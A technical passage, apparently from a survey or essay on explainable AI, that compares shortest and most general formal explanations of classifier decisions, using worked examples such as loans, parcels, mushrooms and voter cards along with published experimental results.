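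A bigger problem for the attention argument is that even the shortest explanation can still be too long to read. Nobody can take in 253 pixel values, let alone 533, and on the Pima Indians dataset the shortest explanation of every rejected instance included all eight of its features.

Explanations can easily be made very short by giving up the guarantee of correctness. Fernandes and Rocha also ran Anchors, a popular sampling method that allows exceptions, and its explanations of accepted credit-card transactions averaged 0.19 features. Nearly all transactions in the dataset belong to one class, so an explanation with no literals often met the required precision of 95%. Lengths are comparable only between explanations that meet the same standard of correctness.

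### Training a network to explain itself briefly

Another approach is to train the model so that short explanations exist and are easy to find. The networks that Bassan and colleagues train in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* produce two outputs, the prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose numbers reach a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network then processes the input a second time, with the chosen features fixed and the others replaced. The training objective is the sum of three penalties:

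- one for wrong predictions;
- one for any change in the prediction on the second pass;
- one for the size of the explanation.

Without the last penalty, the network could select every feature, which is always sufficient. The replacement values can be a fixed baseline, random samples, or values an attack algorithm picks to try to change the prediction.

In tests on images and text, this training produced concise explanations much faster than methods that search for them afterwards, with comparable predictive performance. But it encourages sufficiency without proving that the selected set is strictly sufficient, because even the attack algorithm can miss an input that would change the prediction. The method also cannot explain an existing model's decisions, because it requires training a new model.

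### Length depends on the vocabulary

All these lengths count literals, so they depend on which features the model uses and which tests the explanation can include. Explaining a digit took 253 pixels, but a person might tell a 3 from an 8 by whether its left side is open, which would be a single literal if the model had such a feature. Similarly, "income from $30,000 to $40,000" is one literal if the explanation can use ranges, but two if it can use only the tests "at least $30,000" and "at most $40,000".

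Explanations of equal length can also differ in how informative they are. Izza and colleagues compare an explanation that fixes two features at exact values with one that gives a range or set of values for each. Both have two literals, but a reader learns much more from the second about which values are enough for the prediction.

Changing the features can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who own a home and have a guarantor, and also those who have a permanent job, no missed payments and no other debts. An applicant who meets all five conditions has two sufficient reasons:

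- {home, guarantor}, with two literals;
- {permanent job, no missed payments, no other debts}, with three.

Parsimony favours the first reason. Suppose the lender replaces the last three features with a single one, "prime customer", which is true exactly when all three conditions hold. The model approves the same people as before, but the second reason is now {prime customer}, which is the shortest because it has only one literal. A lender that designs the features can therefore still influence which explanation is selected, even though the criterion was fixed in advance to stop it from picking the one it prefers.

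Defenders of parsimony can reply that the vocabulary should consist of terms the reader understands. Coste-Marquis and Marquis illustrate this with Abraham, a patient with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome. The diagnosis is one literal, but he does not understand it. In terms he knows, it becomes three literals: his vision is blurred, he does not have myopia, and his disease is hereditary. The doctor has also noticed the "thumb sign", which becomes two literals: his thumb is hypermobile, and it is longer than usual.

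In the loan example, this rule restores a stable ranking. An applicant who has never heard of a "prime customer" needs the three original conditions spelled out, so {home, guarantor} is again the shortest, however the lender stores its data. But someone now has to find out what the reader understands, which makes length less appealing, since part of its appeal was that it needed no data. The ranking can also differ between readers, because a loan officer who uses the term every day could reasonably count it as one literal.

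Translation can change an explanation's meaning or length. Abraham's vocabulary has an exact equivalent for "thumb sign" but not for "Marfan syndrome". The three facts follow from the diagnosis but are not equivalent to it, and Coste-Marquis and Marquis point out that they no longer count as an explanation of his blurred vision in the sense that the diagnosis did. Even when an exact translation exists, it can be exponentially longer or shorter than the original. The reply therefore works best for models whose features are already everyday terms, such as the questions on a loan form. It is much harder to apply to pixels, because there is no ready-made list of concepts that both the model and the reader use.

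### The appeal to memory limits

Izza and colleagues argue that explanations should be short because human decision makers have cognitive limits. The classic source for such a limit is the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which noted that people can repeat back only about seven items immediately after hearing them. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that the limit is closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

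A memory limit of four or seven items is a good reason to doubt that anyone can keep 44 literals about a rejected e-mail in mind. But it does not favour two literals over three, since both fit within it. Both estimates also come from tasks in which people had to remember items that were no longer in front of them, while someone reading a written explanation can look back at it.

Miller's limit also applies to *chunks*, the units that a person treats as one item, and people can learn to form larger ones. He described a man who learned to regroup strings of 0s and 1s into larger numbers and could then repeat about 40 binary digits. Several literals may likewise form one chunk. One applicant might remember "permanent job, no missed payments, no other debts" as the single idea of a reliable payer, while another remembers three separate facts. Memory research therefore supports a rough upper limit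 on length, and both of the applicant's sufficient reasons are within it. Finding out whether readers understand the shorter one better requires experiments on explanations themselves.

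## The case for the most general explanation

Counting literals measures how much a person has to read, not how much they learn about the model. Every sufficient reason is also a rule that applies to other instances. For x1 OR (x2 AND x3), the reason {x1} determines the output for four of the eight possible inputs, while {x2, x3} determines it for two. Researchers who put generality first prefer the rule that covers more inputs.

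The main argument for the most general explanation is that a rule covering many cases shows a regularity in the model, whereas a rule that fits a single applicant may only redescribe her. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who gets only one explanation should get the one that applies most broadly, since it is the most likely to seem sensible. They do not test this on readers.

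Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, offer some theoretical support. They consider all the functions that a training method might have produced and that give the observed prediction, and call an explanation informative if the functions that also share it form a simpler family. By this standard, several popular kinds of explanation for single data points are not informative about complex models. An explanation can become informative if the developer also attests that it holds throughout a region around the point. This is a good reason to report where an explanation holds, although it does not prove that the explanation that holds over the largest region is the most informative.

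A general explanation is also easier to check. If a lender states that owning a home and having a guarantor was enough for approval, anyone with access to the records can look for other applicants who had both. If any of them was refused, the explanation is wrong. With 300 such applicants, there are 300 chances to find an error, but an explanation that applies to nobody else can't be checked this way.

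### Coverage and subsumption

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) define generality precisely for data whose features depend on each other. In such data, some combinations of values are impossible, and some values force others (if it rains, the road is wet). They therefore consider only possible instances, meaning those that satisfy a stated list of constraints. The *coverage* of a set of literals is the set of possible instances that satisfy all of them. One set of literals *subsumes* another if it covers every instance the other covers, and *strictly* subsumes it if it also covers at least one more.

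A coverage-based explanation of an instance is then a set of literals that meets three conditions:

1. All its literals are true of the instance.
2. Every possible instance that satisfies them gets the same prediction.
3. No other set that meets the first two conditions strictly subsumes it.

The main example is a classifier with two features, gender and pregnancy, and the constraint that only women can be pregnant. The classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant.

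| Possible instance | Output | Satisfies {woman} | Satisfies {pregnant} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, not pregnant | 0 | no | no |
| Woman, not pregnant | 1 | yes | no |
| Woman, pregnant | 1 | yes | yes |

For the pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both sufficient reasons with one literal each, so parsimony does not distinguish them. But {woman} covers two possible instances, pregnant and non-pregnant women, while {pregnant} covers only the first. {woman} therefore strictly subsumes {pregnant} and is the only coverage-based explanation. Without the constraint that men cannot be pregnant, {pregnant} would also cover pregnant men, and each reason would cover two instances.

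The same test can expose an accidental correlation. Suppose a different model reads only the pregnancy feature and outputs 1 for anyone who is not pregnant. Although the model ignores gender, {man} is a sufficient reason for a man under the constraint, because being a man rules out pregnancy. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous. {not pregnant} covers women as well as men, so it strictly subsumes {man} and removes it from the list.

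Constraints can create many superfluous explanations. One of Cooper and Amgoud's examples resembles the majority vote over 15 features. Suppose the data also contain a sixteenth feature, which is 1 exactly when at least 8 of the other 15 are, and the model simply outputs this feature. If all sixteen equal 1, the sixteenth feature alone is a sufficient reason, and so is every set of 8 of the other 15, for a total of 6,436. The sixteenth feature covers 16,384 of the 32,768 possible instances. Each set of eight covers only 128 of those 16,384, so only the sixteenth feature remains once less general explanations are discarded.

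This example also reveals a weakness. Suppose instead that the model counts the votes of the first 15 features and never reads the sixteenth. It gives the same output on every possible instance as the model that reads only the sixteenth, so its coverage-based explanation is also the same. The most general explanation now names the sixteenth feature, which the model does not use. Subsumption removes an explanation based on an accidental correlation when it covers fewer cases than one based on the features the model reads, but favours it when it covers more. To find out which features the model reads, an auditor would have to vary them independently, which requires considering impossible instances.

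Subsumption also leaves many choices open, because it compares sets of instances rather than their sizes. In x1 OR (x2 AND x3), {x1} covers twice as many inputs as {x2, x3} but does not subsume {x2, x3}, because the input (0,1,1) satisfies {x2, x3} and not {x1}. Both explanations therefore remain, and choosing between them requires counting instances. Cooper and Amgoud prove that without constraints the subset-minimal coverage-based explanations are exactly the ordinary sufficient reasons. The majority vote over 15 features therefore keeps all 6,435 of its sufficient reasons.

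### Why conciseness comes second

Coverage alone would allow explanations with superfluous literals. Suppose every possible instance that satisfies {f1, f2} also satisfies {f3}, and vice versa. Then {f1, f2}, {f3} and the combined set {f1, f2, f3} all have the same coverage. None of them strictly subsumes another, so if one is a coverage-based explanation, all three are.

Cooper and Amgoud therefore add a second filter, which keeps only subset-minimal explanations and so removes {f1, f2, f3}. They justify it by people's limited capacity to process information. Both {f1, f2} and {f3} pass this filter because neither contains the other. A final step keeps one explanation from each group with identical coverage. The definition allows either to be kept, so a user who prefers short explanations can choose {f3} without losing generality.

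If the lender in the loan model records "prime customer" alongside the three conditions that define it, then {prime customer} and {permanent job, no missed payments, no other debts} cover the same applicants. Counting literals ranks them differently because the first has one and the second has three, but scoring by coverage treats them as the same explanation.

### The cost of checking every rival

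Checking whether a set of literals guarantees a prediction is already co-NP-complete, because the search for a counterexample may have to consider a huge number of inputs. Testing coverage also requires checking whether each rival set of literals that might cover more has a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing a coverage-based explanation is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ consists of the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that describes how hard it is to find minimum-size explanations of neural networks.

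The difficulty disappears if only a sample of instances matters. With m instances and n features, finding a coverage-based explanation takes time proportional to at most m²n². For 1,000 instances and 20 features, that is 400 million basic steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. The method needs only the model's predictions for the sample, so it also works when nobody can write the model as a formula.

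Cooper and Amgoud use a sample of four second-hand cars that can illustrate the procedure.

| Car | Power | Colour | Equipment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | white | high | expensive |
| 2 | high | white | medium | expensive |
| 3 | medium | red | low | not expensive |
| 4 | high | blue | low | expensive |

To explain car 1, the program starts with all three of its literals, which cover only car 1. It then compares car 1 with a car outside the coverage and keeps only the literals that both share. Car 2 shares high power and white. No car in the sample with these two values has a different prediction, so {high power, white} replaces the original set and covers two cars. The comparison with car 4 leaves {high power}, which covers three. The comparison with car 3 leaves no literals, and an empty set cannot guarantee anything because it covers every car, so the program stops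 at {high power}.

### From single values to ranges

In the explanations so far, each literal fixes a feature at one value. This works poorly for numeric features, because an explanation that holds for a height of 1.825 metres implies nothing about a height of 1.82. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) widens each literal to a range or set of values that still guarantees the prediction, and calls the result an *inflated explanation*.

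In their example, a model calculates a student's grade from four marks between 0 and 10. The final score is the higher of 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework and the mark for an optional research project. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. One sufficient reason is {quiz = 5, project = 8}. The project mark keeps the score at 8 or more, and with a quiz mark of 5, perfect exam and homework marks would raise it only to 8.5.

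The program now widens the quiz mark in steps of 0.2. The upper limit must allow for perfect exam and homework marks, which contribute 7 points, so the quiz must add less than 2 points. That permits a quiz mark of 6.6 but not 6.8. The lower limit is 0, because the project alone still secures the B. The project mark can rise to 8.8 without making an A possible, and can fall to 7. The explanation becomes "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8". It still has two literals, but if all marks are whole numbers, it fits 14 of the 121 combinations of quiz and project marks instead of one.

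Izza and colleagues applied this to random forests for 38 datasets. Some widening was possible on all but three, and it took 7 seconds on average. But widening the range of one feature can limit how far another can widen. Suppose a model accepts applicants whose two test scores, each from 0 to 10, add up to at least 10, and an applicant scored 8 on both. If the program widens the range of the first score as far as possible, it gets "first score at least 2, second at least 8", which covers 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the space of scores. Neither range can grow further, yet "both scores at least 5" covers 25%.

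The 2025 work finds the explanation with the largest coverage for *tree ensembles*, models that combine many decision trees. As in the test-score example, coverage is the product of the shares of each feature's range that the explanation allows. The search works like the one for minimum-size explanations, but instead of the smallest set of literals, each proposal is the largest region around the instance that avoids every counterexample found so far. The search is finite because trees compare each feature with a limited number of thresholds.

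Izza and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets, with 25 instances each for the random forests. The table gives averages for five of them.

| Dataset | Coverage, ordinary widening | Coverage, most general | Literals, ordinary widening | Literals, most general | Seconds, most general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 2.59% | 8.94% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.19 |
| Appendicitis | 5.30% | 18.44% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 97.23 |
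| Bupa (liver disorders) | 0.39% | 4.20% | 4.7 | 4.6 | 13.02 |
| Lupus | 19.93% | 26.58% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.94 |
| Car | 52.42% | 53.61% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.14 |

Average coverage at least doubled on six of the 12 datasets, and for one instance the most general explanation covered 6,350 times as much as the ordinary one. Boosted trees, which add the trees' scores instead of counting votes, showed similar gains on five datasets. The search finished within the 15-minute limit for every instance when it used an integer programming solver.

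These gains are large enough to show that the order of widening should not decide what a person is told. They mostly required no extra length, though the lupus explanations grew slightly longer. However, the percentages measure shares of a mathematical space, not of patients. An explanation that allows heights from 1.80 to 2.50 metres scores as much for the last ten centimetres, which include almost nobody, as for the first ten.

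### Which instances to count

The main objection to generality is that the score depends on which instances someone counts. The loan applicant with two sufficient reasons illustrates how much. Suppose that of the lender's 1,000 past applicants, 40 had a home and a guarantor, and 300 had a permanent job, no missed payments and no other debts. The last two columns show the scores after the lender merges those three conditions into one feature, "prime customer".

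| Instances counted | {home, guarantor} | {job, no missed payments, no debts} | {home, guarantor} after merging | {prime customer} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Whole feature space | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Past applicants | 4% | 30% | 4% | 30% |

Before the merger, {home, guarantor} is more general at radius 1 and in the whole feature space, but far less general among real applicants. The merger reverses the first two rankings. Only the count of past applicants stays the same, because it is a count of people rather than combinations of feature values. Generality therefore avoids parsimony's dependence on vocabulary only if it is measured over a fixed population.

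Each choice has a drawback. A small radius includes only near-copies of the applicant, some of whom may not exist, and reveals little about how the model treats anyone else. The whole feature space gives impossible or very rare combinations the same weight as common ones. A dataset reflects who applied in the past, so it may contain few people from a group the lender has discouraged from applying. A lender who can choose the population after seeing the scores can also influence which explanation ranks first.

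Izza and colleagues offer weighting by the training data as an alternative measure, but it only partly solves the problem. Their formula finds the share of records within each feature's range and multiplies the shares, as if the features were independent. If half of all patients are women and 2% are pregnant, the formula gives pregnant women a share of 1%, but the true share is 2% because all pregnant patients are women. Counting the records that satisfy the whole explanation avoids this error.

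Even subsumption depends on which instances count as possible. Trans men can be pregnant, so the constraint in Cooper and Amgoud's example has exceptions. If the possible instances include a pregnant man, that instance satisfies {pregnant} but not {woman}, so neither explanation subsumes the other and both remain.

### Explanations that contradict each other

An explanation can hold for every sampled instance and still be false elsewhere, which is a more serious problem than an unrepresentative count. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a model that outputs 1 if f1 and f2 are both 1, or if f3 and f4 are. In their sample of six instances, f2 happens to be 1 whenever f1 is, so the literal f1 = 1 looks sufficient, although the model outputs 0 for (1,0,0,0). They count it as an advantage that sample-based explanations may be shorter, but this one is shorter only because it omits f2 = 1, which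 it needs to be sufficient.

Two such explanations can contradict each other. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal and an eagle as a non-mammal. The explanations are that the mouse feeds its young milk and that the eagle lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations guarantee opposite answers for it. Cooper and Amgoud's *coherence* property rules this out by requiring that, if two instances get different predictions, no possible instance satisfies an explanation of each.

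Sufficient reasons that hold for every possible instance are always coherent, because an instance that satisfied the reasons for two different classes would have to receive both classes. Explanations based on a sample can be incoherent if the sample contains no such instance. In the sample of cars, high power explains why car 1 is expensive and being red explains why car 3 is not. A powerful red car would satisfy both explanations, but the sample contains none.

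A more careful choice would avoid that clash, for instance by explaining car 3 with its medium power. But careful choice does not always help. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method can always give an explanation made of the instance's own values, leave out every literal that is superfluous in the sample, and remain coherent. A different sample, with only power and colour as features, illustrates why:

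- high power and white: expensive;
- low power and white: not expensive;
- low power and red: not expensive;
- low power and blue: expensive.

White cannot explain the first car's price, because the second car is white too. The only explanation of the first car's price without a superfluous literal is {high power}. Low power cannot explain the third car's price, because the fourth car has low power and is expensive, so the explanation must be {red}. A powerful red car again satisfies both explanations, and this time there is no alternative to either.

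Amgoud and colleagues restore coherence by allowing explanations to include some literals that the sample does not require. If the first explanation becomes {high power, white}, no car can satisfy both it and {red}. Their methods are the first to guarantee both coherence and an explanation for every instance, and some run in polynomial time. One method explains a simpler model that imitates the original. Its explanations are coherent because the simpler model, like any function, gives each input only one class.

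### When an imitating model does the counting

A coherent set of explanations can still be wrong about the original model. ASTERYX, for example, also relies on an imitating model, and Boumazouza and colleagues report that their random forests generally agree with the original classifier in about 95% of cases. In a neighbourhood of 200 instances, a forest with that agreement rate would label about ten differently from the classifier.

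Whether an instance satisfies a set of literals does not depend on any model, so the forest's errors do not affect the count of neighbours that satisfy a sufficient reason. The forest can still be wrong about whether the reason is sufficient. If all ten of its errors fall among the neighbours an explanation covers, the guarantee still holds for 90% of them when the explanation covers 100, but for only 50% when it covers 20. A general explanation is therefore less vulnerable to a given number of errors. But the forest may have missed the exceptions that would have narrowed the explanation. Choosing the most general of thousands of explanations then tends to favour those that the forest makes look more general than they are.

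Prediction errors affect counterfactual explanations more, because testing whether a neighbour shares a counterfactual with two literals takes four predictions, one for the neighbour itself and three for the flips. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. With the forest's accuracy in the voting example, one or two of the 17 instances at radius 1 could easily have the wrong label, which would be enough to erase the one-instance lead of {X4, X12} over the counterfactuals ranked below it.

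Anyone who can query the original model can detect many of these errors by running every record that an explanation covers through the model and counting how many get the expected prediction. For a dataset of 1,000 records, this takes at most 1,000 predictions per explanation, so it is practical for the few highest-ranked explanations. The check replaces the forest's labels with the original model's, but it does not restore a guarantee for unseen inputs.

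The choice of population is harder to settle by computation, but it can be made open to inspection. Others can verify the claim "this reason applied to 300 of last year's 1,000 applicants", but not "generality 0.3", which doesn't identify the population. If the population consists of possible instances instead of records, publishing the constraints that define it serves the same purpose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists the ability to impose such requirements explicitly and check them among the strengths of solver-based methods. Someone still has to write the constraints. Cooper and Amgoud suggest learning them from data, but a combination missing from a dataset may be rare rather than impossible.

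Subsumption offers a stronger reply, but in fewer cases. If every possible instance that satisfies one explanation also satisfies another, this also holds within any group of possible instances, whether a neighbourhood, a dataset or last year's applicants. As long as the constraint holds, {pregnant} cannot cover more people than {woman} in any population. The objection therefore applies only to pairs of explanations that each cover some instance the other does not, such as the loan applicant's two reasons. For those pairs, the population has to be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

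## When the two rankings agree and when they conflict

Adding a condition to a rule can never make it apply to more cases, which is probably why people often treat "short" and "general" as the same thing. Cooper and Amgoud state formally that if one set of literals contains another, the smaller set covers every instance the larger one does, whichever instances we count. But this does not help rank the sufficient reasons for a decision, because none of them contains another. For example, {x1} and {x2, x3} are sufficient reasons for x1 OR (x2 AND x3) that share no literals, so comparing their coverage needs a different argument.

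### Why the rankings agree for yes/no features

Suppose a model has n yes/no features, and the neighbourhood contains every instance that differs from the explained one in at most r of them. Let e be a sufficient reason with k literals. The generality of e depends on its extent, which is the set of neighbours that get the same prediction and share e as a sufficient reason.

Any neighbour that satisfies e meets both requirements. It gets the same prediction because e guarantees that prediction. It also has e as a sufficient reason because no smaller part of e guarantees the prediction, and this depends only on the model, not on the instance. The extent is therefore the set of neighbours that satisfy e.

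These neighbours can differ from the explained instance only in the n − k features that e leaves free. There are C(n − k, i) ways to change exactly i of them, so e covers

C(n − k, 0) + C(n − k, 1) + … + C(n − k, r)

instances. The formula contains the length of e but nothing about which literals e consists of. A sufficient reason with k + 1 literals has one free feature fewer, and covers

C(n − k − 1, 0) + … + C(n − k − 1, r − 1)

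fewer instances. This difference is at least 1 whenever r is at least 1, so coverage falls with every extra literal. The table gives the share of the neighbourhood that a sufficient reason covers in a model with 16 yes/no features.

| Literals | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 16 (all inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 82% | 67% | 43% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 49% | 22% | 3.1% |
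| 9 | 47% | 21% | 3.9% | 0.2% |

Under these conditions parsimony and generality produce the same ranking, including the same ties. This is why the House member's three sufficient reasons kept their order at both radii, and why the 6,435 sufficient reasons in the majority vote all tied on generality. The ASTERYX scores of Boumazouza and colleagues meet these conditions if the user can count the whole neighbourhood, so both scores rank sufficient reasons in the same order.

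The derivation makes four assumptions:

- every feature has the same number of values;
- the neighbourhood includes every instance within the radius and counts each one once;
- every combination of values is possible;
- the explanation is a sufficient reason, not a counterfactual.

Features can also have more than two values. If every feature has d values, there are C(n − k, i) × (d − 1)^i ways to change i free features, and the total still falls as k grows. But dropping any one of the four assumptions can make a longer explanation rank above a shorter one.

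### Features with different numbers of values

Suppose a model flags a parcel for inspection if its label is red, or if the parcel is heavy, fragile and uninsured. Labels come in ten colours, and the other three features are yes/no. A heavy, fragile, uninsured parcel with a red label has two sufficient reasons for being flagged. {red} has one literal and covers 8 parcels, one for each combination of the yes/no features. {heavy, fragile, uninsured} has three literals and covers 10 parcels, one for each colour. So {red} ranks higher on parsimony, but {heavy, fragile, uninsured} ranks higher on generality.

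A literal on a feature with d values keeps 1/d of the feature space. The colour literal keeps a tenth, while three yes/no literals together keep an eighth, so the longer reason is more general. Adding a fourth yes/no literal would make the longer reason narrower than the colour literal.

With a smaller radius the gap is much wider:

| Radius | Parcels in the neighbourhood | Covered by {red} | Covered by {heavy, fragile, uninsured} |
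|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 43 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 71 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 10 |

At radius 1, each of the other nine colours counts as a separate neighbour, so fixing the colour rules out nine neighbours, while fixing a yes/no feature rules out only one. The colour literal reduces coverage as much as nine yes/no literals at this radius, but only as much as three to four of them in the whole feature space. Someone who picks a small radius to stay close to the explained instance also penalises, perhaps without noticing, explanations that mention features with many values.

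The inflated explanations of Izza and colleagues, which allow several values per literal, only sometimes remove the conflict. If the model also flagged parcels with orange labels, "red or orange" would cover 16 parcels, and the one-literal reason would rank first on both criteria. But in the original example, red is the only colour that triggers an inspection, so no other colour can be added to the literal and the conflict remains.

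Recoding the data removes the conflict only if impossible parcels are counted. A programmer can replace the colour with ten yes/no features, such as "the label is red" and "the label is blue". The resulting 13 yes/no features have 8,192 combinations, of which {red} covers half and {heavy, fragile, uninsured} covers an eighth, so the rankings agree. But 8,112 of these combinations describe parcels that cannot exist, with several label colours at once or none. The rankings still conflict when only the original 80 possible parcels are counted.

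### Length measured in bits

Real data rarely contain every combination equally often. The fewer people satisfy a yes/no literal, the more it narrows an explanation, and a formula from information theory gives the amount.

Let P(e) be the share of records that satisfy an explanation e with the literals l1, …, lk. Applying the literals one at a time gives

P(e) = P(l1) × P(l2 | l1) × … × P(lk | l1, …, lk−1),

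where P(l2 | l1) is the share of the records satisfying l1 that also satisfy l2. Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 turns the product into a sum:

−log2 P(e) = −log2 P(l1) − log2 P(l2 | l1) − … − log2 P(lk | l1, …, lk−1).

Each term on the right is the *surprise* of one literal, in bits, given the literals before it. A literal has a surprise of 1 bit if half of the remaining records satisfy it, 2 bits if a quarter do, 0.15 bits if 90% do, and 0 bits if all do. The lower the total, the more records the explanation covers. Ranking by generality is therefore the same as ranking by length, if length is measured in bits under the data rather than in number of literals.

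If every yes/no feature is evenly split and independent of the others, each literal adds exactly one bit. The total number of bits then equals the number of literals, so the two criteria agree. In the parcel example, where all 80 parcels count equally, the red label adds log2 10 = 3.32 bits and the three yes/no literals together add 3.

The loan applicant with two sufficient reasons shows how far the scores can diverge. Of the lender's 1,000 past applicants, 40 satisfied the first reason and 300 satisfied the second. The numbers of applicants left after each step below are invented to match those totals.

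| Literal | Applicants left | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| home | 200 | 2.32 |
| guarantor | 40 | 2.32 |
| **Total for {home, guarantor}** | 40 | **4.64** |
| permanent job | 600 | 0.74 |
| no missed payments | 450 | 0.42 |
| no other debts | 300 | 0.58 |
| **Total for {job, no missed payments, no debts}** | 300 | **1.74** |

The reason with three literals is much shorter in bits, because each literal describes most of the remaining applicants. The number of bits a single literal adds depends on the order. If only 50 of the 1,000 applicants had a guarantor, putting that literal first would add 4.32 bits, and the home literal would then add only 0.32. The total is 4.64 bits in either order, so the order doesn't affect the ranking.

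The formula also limits how far apart the lengths can be when the criteria conflict. Suppose every literal adds between 0.5 and 2 bits, meaning that between 25% and 71% of the remaining records satisfy it. Two literals then add at most 4 bits and nine add at least 4.5, so a two-literal reason must be more general than any reason with nine or more literals. In general, the criteria cannot conflict if the ratio of the longer length to the shorter exceeds the ratio of the most bits a literal can add to the fewest. If some literals add almost no bits, this limit is too high to be useful.

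The number of bits measures how far an explanation narrows down the records, not how long it takes to read. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) notes that a trunk is enough to identify an elephant among animals. A fuller description adds that the animal is heavy, large and grey, with big ears and tusks. If every animal with a trunk has these five properties, they add zero bits, so both descriptions are equally general and only parsimony can separate them.

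Sampling can also make data uneven, as in the digit experiments, which used about 200 neighbours per image. In a random sample of 200 inputs with yes/no features, a two-literal reason would cover about 50 inputs and a three-literal reason about 25, so the shorter reason would almost always cover more. But a ten-literal reason would cover 0.2 inputs on average and an eleven-literal reason 0.1. Most samples would contain no input covered by either reason, so the two would tie, and when they didn't, which one ranked higher would depend largely on chance.

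### A five-condition rule for poisonous mushrooms

A standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms provides a real example of a longer rule covering more cases than a shorter one. Fürnkranz and his co-authors compare two lists of rules for recognising the poisonous mushrooms. The program that produced the lists builds each rule one condition at a time, using a scoring formula to choose the next condition. The conventional formula gives higher scores to conditions that quickly exclude edible mushrooms, while an "inverted" version puts more weight on keeping as many poisonous mushrooms as possible within the rule.

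The first rule in the conventional list has one condition, a foul odour, while the first rule in the inverted list has five: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk surface above the ring.

| | Conventional list | Inverted list |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the first rule | 1 | 5 |
| Poisonous mushrooms it covers | 2,160 | 2,192 |
| Edible mushrooms it covers | 0 | 0 |
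| Cost of the first rule in bits | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Rules in the list | 11 | 7 |
| Average conditions per rule | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Average mushrooms per rule | 356 | 559 |

The total penalty for the five conditions is slightly smaller than the penalty for the single condition about odour. On average, each of the five holds for 77% of the mushrooms that satisfy the conditions before it. This fits how the inverted formula works, since a program meant to keep poisonous mushrooms will tend to contain conditions that exclude few of them.

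The criteria can conflict over a decision only if both rules apply to the same mushroom. The data contain 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, and the two rules cover 2,160 and 2,192 of them, so at least 436 satisfy both. For each of these, someone who wanted the shortest rule would cite the odour, while someone who wanted the most general one would cite the other five properties.

The lead is only 32 mushrooms, or 1.5%, and Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the two rules as having roughly the same degree of generality. The example is better evidence that four extra conditions need not reduce coverage than that longer rules usually cover more. The averages per rule also need care. The counts in each list add up to exactly 3,916, so the counts for later rules seem to include only the mushrooms that earlier rules missed. Later rules may cover more mushrooms than their counts show, so only the first rules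 are directly comparable.

The five-condition rule may also contain an unnecessary condition. Without it, the rule would have four conditions and cover at least as many mushrooms as before. It would still be longer than the odour rule and cover more mushrooms.

### When one value implies others

The conflicts over parcels, applicants and mushrooms all depend on which cases someone counts, but a dependency between features can produce a conflict that no choice of cases will reverse.

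Suppose a model accepts anyone who is both an adult and a citizen, and only adult citizens can hold a voter card. An adult citizen with a card has two sufficient reasons. {voter card} has one literal, and it guarantees acceptance because every possible card holder is an adult citizen. {adult, citizen} has two literals. Of the eight combinations of the three features, five are possible:

| Adult | Citizen | Voter card | Accepted | Satisfies {voter card} | Satisfies {adult, citizen} |
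|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The longer reason strictly subsumes the shorter one, so the card cannot cover more people than the longer reason does in any population. The two tie if the records contain no adult citizen without a card.

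The information formula gives the same result. Every card holder is an adult citizen, so the share of people who hold a card equals the share of people who are adult citizens multiplied by the fraction of adult citizens who hold a card. The number of bits for {voter card} is therefore the number for {adult, citizen} plus the surprise, in bits, of finding a card among adult citizens, which cannot be negative.

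The difference in length has no limit. Suppose a model had ten requirements and a certificate proved that someone met all of them. The certificate would rank higher on parsimony because it uses one literal instead of ten, but the list of requirements would rank higher or tie on generality.

Parsimony also selects a feature that the model never uses. If someone forged a card, the constraint would no longer hold, so the guarantee would fail, but {adult, citizen} would still be sufficient. This example favours generality, but in the earlier one, where a sixteenth feature records the outcome of a vote, the most general explanation named an unused feature.

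### Short counterfactuals that rarely work

For counterfactual explanations, the criteria can conflict even if all features are yes/no, every combination is possible and each counts once. Suppose a lender approves an application in two cases:

- the applicant has a large deposit, a permanent job, no missed payments and no other debts;
- the applicant has a home and a guarantor.

The formula for this is f = (x1 AND c1 AND c2 AND c3) OR (x2 AND x3), where x1 is the deposit, c1 to c3 are the job, the payments and the debts, and x2 and x3 are the home and the guarantor. The lender turns down an applicant who has a permanent job, no missed payments and no other debts, but no deposit, home or guarantor.

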